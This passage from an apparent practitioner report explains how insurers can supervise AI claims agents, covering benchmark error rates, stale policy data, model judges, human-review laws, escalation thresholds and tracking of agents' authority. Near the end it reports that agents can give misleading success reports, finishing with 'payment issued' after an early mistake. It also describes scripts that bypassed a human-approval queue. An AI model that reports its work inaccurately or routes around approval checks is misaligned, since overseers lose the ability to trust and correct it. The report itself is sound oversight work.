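| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 74.23% | 47.54% |

GPT-5.6-Sol was the best model on single rules, yet it got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. Most of that drop comes from having many rules to get right. If a model judges each of 23 rules correctly with probability 0.9548, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 23 right with probability 0.9548²³, or about 35%. A supervisor told that an agent is 95% accurate should therefore ask whether that means 95% of rules or 95% of claims. But mistakes aren't always independent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse than Qwen3.5-27B on single rules but got every rule right in far more claims, so its mistakes must be concentrated in fewer claims.

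The six models made the right payout decision in 74.23% to 80.19% of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 47.54% to 73.15%. Kimi-K2.6 ranked first on the decision alone, so an insurer that tested only approvals and refusals might have chosen it, but it ranked fifth when the amount also had to be right.

The averages also hide large differences between claim types. All six models did worst on medical claims, where they got between 65.05% and 73.51% of payout decisions right. Kimi-K2.6 scored 86.80% on car claims and 78.40% on property, while Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 76.36% on car claims and 84.24% on property. A household insurer would do better to look at the property results than at the overall ranking.

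Many mistakes were masked, meaning that the model misjudged at least one rule but still reached the right payout decision. Depending on the model, this happened in 48.20% to 67.49% of all claims. In property claims, GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged whether an expense fell under an exclusion 44.00% of the time. The rate was almost the same, 43.91%, among claims with masked mistakes. A supervisor who read only the wrongly decided claims would miss many of these mistakes.

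A stricter test used pairs of claims that should get the same payment but differ in one of the three intermediate judgements. Suppose a claim fails both because the policy has lapsed and because it excludes the cause of the loss. If the facts change so that the exclusion no longer applies, the correct payment is still zero. An agent that still applies the exclusion pays the right amount, but it will wrongly refuse the next household with the same cause and an active policy. Each model got both payments right in 111 to 147 pairs, but misjudged the changed judgement in 27.41% to 68.03% of those pairs.

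These figures probably overstate how often bad reasoning led to a good result. The models answered the questions about rules, intermediate judgements and payouts in separate requests, without seeing their earlier answers, so a model may have misjudged a rule that it did not use to decide the payout. An insurer's agent, by contrast, works in steps that depend on each other, and its trace shows which facts it used.

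Every model did worst on event and cause, but other mistakes were more closely tied to wrong outcomes. GPT-5.6-Sol got event and cause wrong in 1,006 claims, and 42.25% of those had a wrong payout decision. The share was higher among the 281 claims where it got eligibility wrong (62.63%) and the 315 where it got coverage and exclusions wrong (59.05%). A mistake about the cause is probably often harmless because several causes lead to the same payment, whereas a household whose policy wasn't in force gets nothing. Still, mistakes about the cause accompanied about 425 wrong payout decisions, compared with about 176 for eligibility. A supervisor who wants to fix the largest source of wrong payouts should therefore start with the cause, but a single eligibility error is reason enough to check that claim's outcome straight away. These figures show only associations, since one claim can contain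 several mistakes.

Four claims experts decided a sample of about a tenth of the families and did much better than the models, getting 96.79% of payout decisions and 96.32% of amounts right on average. They did best on event and cause, with 97.61% right, compared with 70.21% to 75.58% for the models. The comparison favours the experts, because they had the rules and formulas throughout, while the models judged the cause and the payout without the rule texts. But the size of the gap suggests that claims experts add the most when working out what happened.

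These percentages don't predict the error rate of a real agent. The files are synthetic and text-only, while real ones have missing pages, blurred photographs and witnesses who contradict each other, which would probably lower the scores. GPT-5.6-Sol also generated the claims it was later tested on, although using another generator changed the payout scores by at most 1.09 percentage points. But a current agent might do considerably better, because the six models tested don't include the strongest ones available in late 2026, and they answered single requests instead of looking things up as an agent would. The gap between scores on single judgements and on whole claims is likely to persist, because it results from the number of judgements a claim requires.

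### Facts that change while the agent works

An agent can also apply the right rule to a fact that is no longer true. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents approving insurance claims in a simulated workplace. The agent first saw the limit on the policy page. When it then opened the claim form, the software changed the limit without notifying it. The correct payment was the claimed sum minus the excess, capped at the current limit. Each model handled the same ten claims twice, once without help and once with the current policy record shown again before approval.

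Without help, Claude Opus 5 got all ten claims right, Claude Sonnet 5 got one and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got none. With the policy on the screen, Opus again got all ten right, Sonnet got nine and Gemini got five. In the runs without help, Opus reopened the policy after the limit had changed all ten times, while Sonnet did so once, even though the instructions gave it a reason to check by mentioning the policy in force at approval.

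The study used only ten claims, and each model tried each one once per condition. Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant in the planned test (p = 0.008), but not after the researchers corrected for all twelve tests in the study (p = 0.078). Gemini's wasn't significant in either. The study therefore shows that this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

In the same study, Opus was given a task in which a clinic's location changed during booking. It got none of 16 bookings right without help, two when it received a reminder to check and a link, and 15 when the new location appeared on the screen. The instructions for this task didn't mention the current record, which may explain why Opus checked so rarely. An insurer shouldn't assume that an agent that checks carefully in one kind of work will do so in another.

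On a claim like Sonnet's, the trace contains a genuine policy page, correct arithmetic and a payment that agrees with both. A supervisor can spot the mistake only by comparing the time of the lookup with the time of the change, and must also know which limit should apply. In this experiment it was the limit at approval, but household claims usually depend on the policy in force when the damage happened. An insurer that copied the remedy by showing its agent the current policy just before payment could introduce a new error into every claim where the policy renewed between the damage and the payment.

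### When the agent and an expert disagree

Even with a written definition, experts don't always agree. The four experts in *InsClaimBench* worked in two pairs, and the members of each pair judged the same claims separately. One pair agreed on 91.54% of judgements and the other on 91.30%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.822 for the first pair and 0.805 for the second. The files were tidy and the questions were mostly single true-or-false ones, so agreement on real claims is probably lower.

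The disagreements were also lopsided. The first pair differed on 458 judgements, and in 332 of these the same expert answered "true". The second pair showed a similar pattern. Random slips would split more evenly, so one member of each pair seems to have read the rules more generously. A clearer definition can remove much of this kind of difference.

Some professional judgements are much less settled. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home into four levels of urgency. Six clinicians graded 500 readings, with three clinicians grading each one. On average, any two of them agreed 59.7% of the time, and all three agreed on 42.8% of readings. When clinicians graded the same reading again, they matched their own earlier grade only about three-quarters of the time. If a supervisor treated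 one clinician's grade as the correct answer, the agent would appear to make many errors that another clinician would not consider errors.

The agent gave 17 readings a grade at least two levels more urgent than the clinicians' majority. Two physicians regraded these, first separately and then together, and classed 11 of the agent's grades as justified and 6 as debatable. They did not uphold the majority's grade in any of the 17. This is good evidence that experts can be wrong when an agent disagrees with them, but weaker evidence that the agent was right, because the physicians could read its reasoning and may have been persuaded by it. They also regraded only cases that the agent had graded as more urgent than the clinicians had, not the 38 it had graded as less urgent. The company that makes the agent paid for the study.

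It seems best to have a second expert decide the disputed claim without knowing what the agent or the first expert decided. The two experts then read the agent's trace together, because the agent may have found a document they both overlooked. They leave the trace until last so that the agent's argument doesn't sway the second opinion. They then record whether the agent was wrong, the first expert was wrong, or the definition allows both answers.

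Suppose an expert at the invented insurer disagrees with the agent on 20 accepted claims. The second look finds that the agent was wrong on 12 and the expert on 3, while 5 could go either way. Assuming the expert was always right would have given the agent 20 errors instead of 12. The five open cases shouldn't count as errors for either of them, but they show where the definition is unclear. Somebody with authority over the definition should decide each case and add it to the definition as an example. If a decision favours customers the insurer has already refused, the insurer should review those claims.

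It also helps to give the second expert some claims on which the agent and the first expert agree, because both may have relied on the same outdated clause. If the second expert reviews only disagreements, that error will go unnoticed.

### How far rules and model judges can go

Every fault that an expert explains can become a written check, so a lot of claims knowledge can move into software. Besides comparing policy versions, programs can confirm that the agent searched all sections of the policy, recalculate the payment and count the days. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and they cost far less than a handler.

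Rules that replace a judgement with a number are riskier. In *DRN 5253224*, a decision on a storm claim, the Financial Ombudsman Service found the insurer's wind-speed criteria reasonable and standard in the industry. But it held that applying a threshold of 55 mph strictly wouldn't always be fair, since slight structural damage can occur from 47 mph. Refusing a claim because the wind reached only 50 mph could therefore follow the rule exactly and still be wrong. It would be safer for such a rule to send borderline claims to a reviewer than to refuse them.

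Model judges, language models that grade another system's work, can assess questions too loose for a fixed rule. How much they catch depends heavily on what the insurer asks them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the judge built into their company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of test conversations, its automated quality check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people confirmed. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects.

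The judge had detected more problems than this suggests. It could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept the brand's tone and personalised its replies, and half of the 30 confirmed problem patterns fitted none of these categories. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, 113 of them under tone. The scores couldn't trigger the alarm, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. An insurer whose judge scores only politeness and clarity would get similar results. It would do better to use the seven parts of the definition as the judge's questions and connect the answers to an alarm.

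In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) had a second copy of the same model challenge an agent's recommendations on 500 underwriting cases, in which an insurer decides whether to take on a risk and on what terms. The critic caught 87% of genuine issues, and the share of correct decisions rose from 92% to 96%. In one case it flagged that a restaurant's application mentioned no alcohol while the attached menu listed a full bar. But neither copy identified that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule. The cases were curated, and Roy and Singh regard their results as an upper bound for real use.

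A careful reader could find the contradiction between the menu and the application without knowing anything about insurance, but only somebody who knew what the daycare meant for the risk could recognise it as a problem. Rules and judges can probably take over most checks for contradictions, missing steps and wrong sums, which would leave the supervisor more time to look for facts whose importance nobody has written down yet. The insurer needs to compare a judge's decisions with experts' decisions to measure what it misses before relying on it.

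The table applies this to typical household claims. Its last column is an estimate of how much of the checking software could do.

| Failure | Evidence in the trace | Knowledge needed to see it | What software could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent applies an old wording to a renewed policy | The retrieved clause has a different version from the policy record | Two wordings are in force at once | Nearly all of it, once somebody reports the change |
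| The agent refuses a hidden slow leak as gradual damage | It retrieves the exclusion but never asks when the household could have noticed | Where leaks stay hidden, and when the exclusion is unfair | Whether it asked, but not whether the answer is believable |
| The agent refuses storm damage because the wind was too weak | One weather station's reading, just under the threshold | Weaker winds can cause damage, and the station may be miles away | Whether the reading is close to the threshold |
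| The agent blames wear and tear for a damaged flat roof | An aerial photograph and no inspection report | What a photograph can prove, and that the insurer must prove an exclusion | Whether a report exists, but not whether it is convincing |
| The agent refuses a collapsed wall under the storm section alone | No search of the other sections | Accidental damage cover may apply | Whether it searched every section |
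| The agent records the wrong cause but pays the right sum | The customer's report mentions a fallen tree, and the recorded cause is a burst pipe | Which causes have separate conditions | A model judge can spot the mismatch but may not know which cause is right |
| The agent uses a limit that has since changed | It looked up the policy before the change and approved the payment afterwards | Which date decides the limit | Nearly all of it, once the date is settled |
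| The agent underpays by applying the limit before the excess | Correct arithmetic in the wrong order | How this policy calculates a payment | All of it, given the correct formula |
| The refusal letter gives the wrong reason | The letter cites a different clause from the one behind the decision | What the customer would need to know to challenge it | Most of it, with a model judge |
| The agent delays a claim by asking for proof it already has | Repeated requests for the same invoice, days apart | Which documents the decision really needs | Repeats and waiting times, but not whether a new request is necessary |

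## Deciding which claims the agent settles alone and which go to a person

Reviewers at the invented insurer take 3,000 of the 10,000 claims each month, and the insurer has to choose those claims before anyone knows which of the agent's decisions are wrong. It first sends reviewers the claims that the law requires a person to decide, however confident the agent is. It then adds claims that meet fixed triggers, such as a high value or an injury, because a mistake on those would do more harm than usual. Finally, it sorts the rest by a threshold on some signal, such as the agent's stated confidence in its answer.

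### Decisions that the law reserves to a person

In the United States, most laws on AI denials concern health insurance. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed such laws in 2026 and finds that they all share the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision on a denial. Iowa's law, in force since July, lets AI do the initial review of a request for prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. But AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading the request, and a qualified reviewer makes the final decision.

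These laws cover less of claims handling than they seem to. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that almost all of them apply to utilization review, which states sometimes define as deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary for a particular patient. They don't necessarily apply to administrative decisions, such as whether the plan excludes the treatment. Deciding on an exclusion is the closest equivalent to most decisions on household claims. Two laws from 2026 do apply to claims for treatment already given. Both deal with downcoding, where the insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. Indiana now prohibits downcoding based solely on AI without a health professional's review, and Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision from 2028.

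Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances. A health professional must review denials. According to RISE Health, the government declined to add further limits on AI in its rule for 2026.

Proposals for household claims have made less progress. Santiago's *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (2026) describes a bill, A5494, that would allow only a person to make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim. Insurers could pay up to $5,000 for each violation. A Florida bill would also have required a qualified person to decide any reduction in a payment. It passed the House by 108 votes to 0 but died in a Senate committee eight days later, on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026).

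The rule most relevant to a US household insurer is the model bulletin the NAIC adopted in 2023. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. KFF notes that the bulletin applies to all state-regulated insurance and explicitly includes claims administration and payment. It calls for decisions that AI makes or supports to comply with existing insurance law and for insurers to put controls in place, and it allows regulators to request test results and audits. It doesn't require a person to make any claim decision, so an insurer can comply while letting an agent refuse claims.

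State rules may also change. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, but not general consumer protection law. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, published by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group that favours the state protections, argues that an executive order alone can't override state law.

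The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not those that handle claims. The Act's main duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee them and keeping their logs, therefore don't generally apply to a household claims agent. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance covers insurers' systems outside the high-risk category, including those used in claims. Under existing insurance law, EIOPA expects human oversight, records and explanations in proportion to the risk. EU data protection law comes closer to reserving decisions for people. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and even where a company relies on the exception for contracts, the customer can demand that a person intervene.

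Older laws can also apply to automated denials. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying health claims in bulk without assessing each one. The allegations didn't necessarily involve AI. The settlement included a fund to compensate people for improper denials.

The invented insurer lets its agent decline small claims, so a law like New Jersey's bill would change its process. If 400 of the 7,000 claims the agent settles alone are refusals, reviewers would have to decide 400 more claims a month, which takes 200 hours at 30 minutes each. But if a law only bans AI as the "sole basis" for denials, an insurer could comply by having somebody confirm each refusal in a few seconds. An early version of the Florida bill would have discouraged this by requiring insurers to identify the person who made the decision, according to Insurance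 Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025).

### Fixed triggers

The insurer sends some claims to a person because a mistake would be serious, even if it is unlikely. Some of these claims are also too rare to test. If one claim in a thousand involves an injury, a test of 375 claims will probably contain none.

Value is the simplest trigger for human review, but the insurer has to choose which value to use. Suppose the limit is $1,000 and the agent wrongly values a $9,000 loss at $900. The agent would settle this claim alone if the limit applied to its proposed payment, but the claim would go to a person if the limit applied to the sum the customer claimed. When the customer hasn't named a sum, the insurer can use the repair quote or send the claim to a reviewer.

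Customers may mention an injury only in passing. Someone reporting a fallen tree might add that it hit a visitor, which turns a simple property claim into a possible liability claim with much more at stake. The trigger therefore has to cover everything the customer wrote or said, as well as the injury box on the form. Vulnerability is even harder to detect, because few customers describe themselves as vulnerable. A human handler would notice that a household has no heating in January or that a power cut has stopped somebody's medical equipment. The insurer can write these circumstances into the trigger and let any employee escalate a claim by hand.

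A trigger for suspected fraud can fill the review queue with honest claims. If 100 of the invented insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and its fraud check flags 80% of those and 5% of the others, reviewers receive 80 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about one flagged claim in seven is fraudulent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the general rule that a false-alarm rate means little until multiplied by the number of cases. In this example, the false alarms take almost 250 hours to review each month, and honest households wait longer for their money.

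Irreversibility deserves its own trigger for human review because even small claims can involve steps the insurer can't undo, such as a payment to a bank account the customer added yesterday, a settlement that rules out any further claim, or an instruction to throw away a carpet that no assessor has seen. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) score the risk of an agent's action by multiplying the other factors by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Removing irreversibility lowered the rank correlation in their validation from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than they got by removing the spread of possible damage or the agent's uncertainty. This is limited evidence about real losses, since the researchers' own rules assigned the scores. Multiplying by irreversibility still makes sense for claims, because an agent that misreads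 a policy while drafting an internal note does no harm until somebody acts on the note.

Jarmak, who writes about agents that produce software, also lists novelty, poor evidence and disagreement between checks as reasons to involve a person. In claims, these could be a type of loss the agent has never handled, a missing repair quote, or a model judge's finding that conflicts with the recorded cause. Jarmak advises against hiding such factors inside one unexplained risk score. A reviewer who sees only "risk 0.7" has to examine the claim from the beginning, when a note such as "new bank account, added yesterday" would have shown what to check.

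A trigger also has to work when the agent or a connected system fails. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that needed human approval, but an audit found that some scripts bypassed it when a required component was missing. A payment system that refuses any payment above the limit without a reviewer's approval is safer than an instruction to the agent. The insurer can test this by switching off the trigger in a copy of the system and trying to pay an unapproved claim above the limit.

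Suppose the fixed triggers select 1,200 of the invented insurer's claims, including the 575 with a fraud alert. The reviewers then have time for 1,800 more, which the insurer must choose from the remaining 8,800.

### What review adds and what it costs

A short formula shows how that choice affects the results. Let c be the share of claims the insurer accepts without review, a the agent's accuracy on those claims, and h the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. Out of N claims, the agent settles cN and gets a·cN right. Reviewers decide the other (1 − c)N and get h·(1 − c)N right. Adding the correct decisions and dividing by N gives the combined reliability, R:

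R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

At the invented insurer, this is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.948, or 94.8%.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, pair this formula with one for cost. If running the agent costs m per claim and a review costs r, the average cost per claim is:

C = m + r·(1 − c)

The insurer pays the agent's cost, m, on every claim, because the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to accept it. In a hypothetical example, the agent costs $1 per claim, a 30-minute review costs $20, and 30% of claims are reviewed. The insurer then spends 1 + 20 × 0.3 = $7 per claim, or $70,000 a month on 10,000 claims. The formula assumes that all reviews cost the same, but a disputed cause of loss can take hours to review, so an insurer with records of handling time should use those instead.

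Suppose the insurer becomes stricter and accepts the agent's decisions on only 5,000 claims, on which the agent is 98% accurate. If the reviewers' accuracy stays at 92%, combined reliability becomes 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.95, or 9,500 correct decisions instead of 9,480. On these figures, the change looks like a waste of money, because the insurer pays $40,000 for 2,000 more reviews and gets only 20 more claims right.

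But reviewers would probably be more than 92% accurate on the 2,000 extra claims, because these are easier than the ones they already had. The agent got 6,720 of the original 7,000 accepted claims right, and 4,900 of the 5,000 that remain, so it was right on 1,820 of the 2,000 that moved and wrong on 180. Reviewers start from the agent's proposal, so their result depends on how many of its errors they correct and how many of its correct proposals they make wrong. If they correct 75% of the errors, or 135 claims, and make 0.5% of the correct proposals wrong, or about 9, the net gain is about 126 correct claims, more than six times the first estimate.

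The same two rates explain the 92%. Of the original 3,000 escalated claims, the agent was right on 2,080 and wrong on 920. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors and wrongly change 0.5% of the correct proposals, 2,760 claims end up right, which is 92%. At the same rates, they would be right on 97.3% of the 2,000 easier claims. A net gain of only 20 correct claims would mean they caught about 16% of the errors in those easier claims instead of 75%.

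| Illustrative policy | Reviews a month | R if reviewers are always 92% accurate | R if they catch 75% of errors and spoil 0.5% of correct proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 7,000 claims | 3,000 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Accept 5,000 claims | 5,000 | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Accept none | 10,000 | 92.0% | 96.6% |

The last row shows how misleading a fixed value of h can be. With h fixed at 92%, reviewing every claim gives worse results than reviewing 3,000. With a fixed catch rate instead, reviewing every claim gives better results, but the final 5,000 reviews add only about 50 correct claims. Each additional correct claim costs roughly $2,000 in those reviews, compared with about $320 in the 2,000 reviews before them.

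A fixed catch rate is also an assumption. Errors may be harder to spot in claims where the agent was confident, and reviewers with two-thirds more work may look less carefully. An insurer can measure the catch rate on a few hundred of the extra claims before it pays for 2,000 reviews every month.

### How READY chooses and tests a threshold

The gain from a threshold depends on whether the signal scores the agent's mistakes lower than its successes. The signal doesn't need to be a true probability. Suppose an agent is right on 85% of the claims where it states 95% confidence and on 60% of those where it states 80%. It is overconfident in both groups, but a threshold of 90% still separates the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

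READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a method for finding such a threshold and testing whether it works. Its developers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, tried it on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", with a confidence percentage. The task resembles a coverage decision, in which an agent searches a long file and applies a written rule.

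Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two sets of 375. On the first set, they looked for the threshold that needed the least review while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points (81% for a target of 76%). They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the second set. Testing it on the same cases they used to choose it would make it look too good, because the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds they chose with the margin passed the test on new cases, compared with 46% of those they chose without it.

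To pass, a system needed a lower confidence bound of at least 76%. This is stricter than requiring an estimate of 76%, because the bound allows for the chance that the accepted test cases happened to be easy. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, kept 264 of the 375 cases and got about 84% of them right, with a lower bound of about 79.5% at 95% confidence. The other 111 cases went to review, where the researchers assumed 90% success. The bound for the whole system was therefore 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 82.6%, so it passed.

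| System | Accuracy alone, first set | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fails at any level |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
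| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to pass, Sonnet needed review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, about a third more. Sonnet's confidence better indicated which cases it had got wrong. Given one case it got right and one it got wrong, its confidence was higher for the right one roughly 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. If the same gap appeared at the invented insurer, using Sonnet instead of GPT-5.4 would mean 960 fewer reviews a month, or 480 fewer hours of work. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so an insurer can't infer one from the other.

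The size of the gap at a single target can be misleading because a system that uses only a few confidence values offers only a few thresholds, and the insurer may have to pick one that is stricter than it needs. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen ranked its cases better, but it needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Before buying an agent, a supervisor should ask what share of cases needs review at several targets and check how many different confidence values the agent produces.

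GLM-5.2 shows why the lower bound matters. It needed the least review of any model, and its estimate of 76.2% was just above the target. But it settled 89% of the cases itself, so its reliability depended almost entirely on its own measured accuracy, and 375 cases weren't enough to rule out a result below 76%. Better reviewers couldn't fix this because they saw only the other 10.9%.

All these results depend on the 90% success rate for reviewers, which the researchers assumed and didn't measure. At that rate, no system whose accepted cases were less than 90% accurate could exceed 90% overall. GPT-5.6-Luna passes only if reviewers succeed at least 89.0% of the time, while Sonnet would pass at a much lower rate. When the researchers lowered the assumed rate to 80%, the average share of cases sent to review across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge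 that reviewers' success can change with the threshold, as it does at the invented insurer, but they hold it constant in their main calculations.

A target of 76% is also low. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, so these agents would have saved little review work at the 94.8% that the invented insurer reaches. Claims may be easier than clinical audits, and stronger models have appeared since, but an insurer can find out whether its agent would do better only by testing it on its own claims.

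Insurance claims complicate that test because they can be related. Four hundred claims from one storm share the same weather record and many of the same repairers, so one misunderstanding can make the agent wrong on all of them. An insurer that counted 400 correct decisions from one storm as independent successes would be too confident in the agent when the next storm comes. READY's method treats related cases as a group when calculating the bound.

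### Thresholds based on expected loss

A single confidence threshold treats a mistake on a $250 freezer of food like one on a $6,000 kitchen floor. Xu and colleagues propose a different rule, which is to intervene when the expected loss this would avoid is at least as large as the extra cost. If q is the chance that the agent is wrong, k the catch rate, L the loss from a mistake and r the cost of a review, the insurer reviews a claim when:

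q · k · L ≥ r

This version leaves out the few correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change. If reviewers catch 75% of the agent's errors and each review costs $20, the $250 food claim needs review when the agent has at least a 10.7% chance of being wrong. For the $6,000 floor claim, the threshold is 0.44%. The insurer would accept the agent's proposal on the food claim without review at 90% confidence, but would want more than 99.5% for the floor claim.

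Here the signal must be a true probability, because the insurer multiplies it by an amount of money. The agent's stated confidence is rarely a true probability without adjustment. The insurer can group past claims by stated confidence, have experts decide them again, and use each group's measured error rate as q. This works for small claims but is difficult for large ones. Even if the experts found no errors, the insurer would need about 670 checked claims to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.44%. For most insurers, a fixed value limit is a cheaper way to handle large claims.

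The rule also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If L includes only the insurer's own costs, the rule will rarely send a refusal to a reviewer, because refusing a claim saves the insurer money. L should include what the household loses, plus an amount for hardship. Someone outside the claims unit should approve that figure, since a small change to it can remove thousands of reviews.

The evidence for the method is promising but indirect. Xu and colleagues found that, on 1,000 real records of agents writing software, controls triggered by their risk measure reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They calculated the losses with their own rules because nobody has published a large set of insurance claims for damage done by agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the labels but doesn't show that real losses would match them.

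Reviewers may not have time for every claim that meets the rule for review. On a normal day, the insurer can rank these claims by the loss a review would avoid per hour of work and start at the top. After a storm, the queue may grow so long that the delay harms customers. The insurer then has to bring in more reviewers, let people wait, or accept more of the agent's decisions. It is better to decide the order of these options before a storm, because a manager with 5,000 waiting claims will be tempted to let the agent settle more of them without working out how many more wrong decisions will result.

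### From shadow running to wider authority

An insurer can collect the evidence for a threshold before it lets the agent settle any claims. In shadow running, the agent records decisions on real claims, while handlers decide the same claims without seeing the agent's decisions. Only the handlers' decisions reach customers. Because the agent's decisions are on file, the insurer can try many thresholds on the same claims. It might choose one using the first month's claims and test it on the second month's, which would also show whether the threshold still works when the season changes.

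Shadow running can't test everything. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish between review after the agent has finished, which an organisation can simulate from saved records, and intervention during the work, which changes what happens next. If a shadow agent needs to ask when the leak began, it can't, because the customer would then hear from two handlers at once. It has to continue with whatever the handler asked. Its questions and letters, and customers' reactions to them, remain untested until it deals with real people. Where the agent and the handler disagree, an expert still has to decide which was right.

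The next step is to have the agent propose decisions for a reviewer to approve or change, and then to let it act alone on a narrow type of claim. Jarmak recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each. In software, hundreds of safe service restarts are no evidence that an agent can replace passwords safely, and the same applies to claims, where a thousand correct payments for spoiled food are no evidence that it can correctly refuse a claim for a slow leak. By this standard, the invented insurer should have kept a separate record of the agent's proposed refusals before letting it decline claims alone.

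That record should include the proposals that reviewers approved, those they rejected, and those that expired before anyone answered. It should also show what reviewers changed. If reviewers approve 490 of 500 proposed payments and correct the amount in 60 of those they approve, the approval rate is 98%, but only 86% of the proposals go through unchanged. An agent acting alone would have paid the wrong amount in those 60 cases.

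Jarmak cites one practitioner's suggestion to widen the agent's authority once reviewers approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports this number. A high approval rate can be misleading even with a large sample. At the invented insurer, reviewers miss a quarter of the agent's errors, so an agent that was wrong on 6% of claims would still have 95% of its proposals approved unchanged. The insurer should also check a sample of the approved claims and track later complaints and corrections. If approvals and later corrections rise together, the reviewers are probably reading less carefully, which is a reason to delay giving the agent more authority.

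Nine unchanged approvals out of ten are much weaker evidence than 90 out of 100, although the percentage is the same. Before looking at the results, the insurer should decide what error rate would make it refuse to widen the agent's authority, and how many claims it needs to detect that rate. If the insurer adopts a new model or substantially changes the agent's instructions, the earlier record is no longer enough to decide whether to widen the agent's authority.

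Some decisions may never produce enough evidence to show that the agent can make them alone. Jarmak recommends a permanent list of actions that need human approval whatever the agent's record, because they are irreversible or could do great harm. The evidence for this advice is thin and comes mostly from software work, but arithmetic supports the advice. If the invented insurer refuses 20 claims a year for suspected fraud, five years without a mistake would give it only 100 cases, which is compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. Each error would be a false accusation against a customer.

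## Measuring how often the agent is wrong

Even with good triggers and a tested threshold, an agent will make mistakes on some of the claims it settles alone. To estimate how many, an insurer needs experts to decide a random sample of those claims again. The experts' time is expensive, but the figures the insurer already has can all be badly misleading. These include how often reviewers correct the agent, how often the agent reports success, and how often customers win appeals.

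Reviewers see only the claims that the insurer picked because the agent seemed likely to be wrong or a mistake would do unusual harm. At the invented insurer, the agent is wrong on 920 of these 3,000 claims, or 31%. Applying that rate to the 7,000 accepted claims would give an estimate of almost 2,150 mistakes, when there are actually 280. The override rate also understates the agent's error rate on the reviewed claims. Reviewers catch 75% of the agent's errors and wrongly change a few correct proposals, so they override about 700 of the 3,000 claims, or 23%.

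If the insurer audited only accepted claims, nobody would check the reviewers' decisions, 240 of which are wrong. The insurer therefore needs a random sample from each group.

### The agent's reports of success

An agent often ends its work on a claim with a status such as "coverage verified, payment issued". A dashboard can turn these statuses into a success rate, but that rate relies on the agent's own reports, which may miss its mistakes. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, contrast agents with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point where they fail. An agent can make a bad decision early, carry on, and finish with a wrong answer that looks complete. For example, if it records the wrong cause for a flooded garage, it can still truthfully report that it completed every later step.

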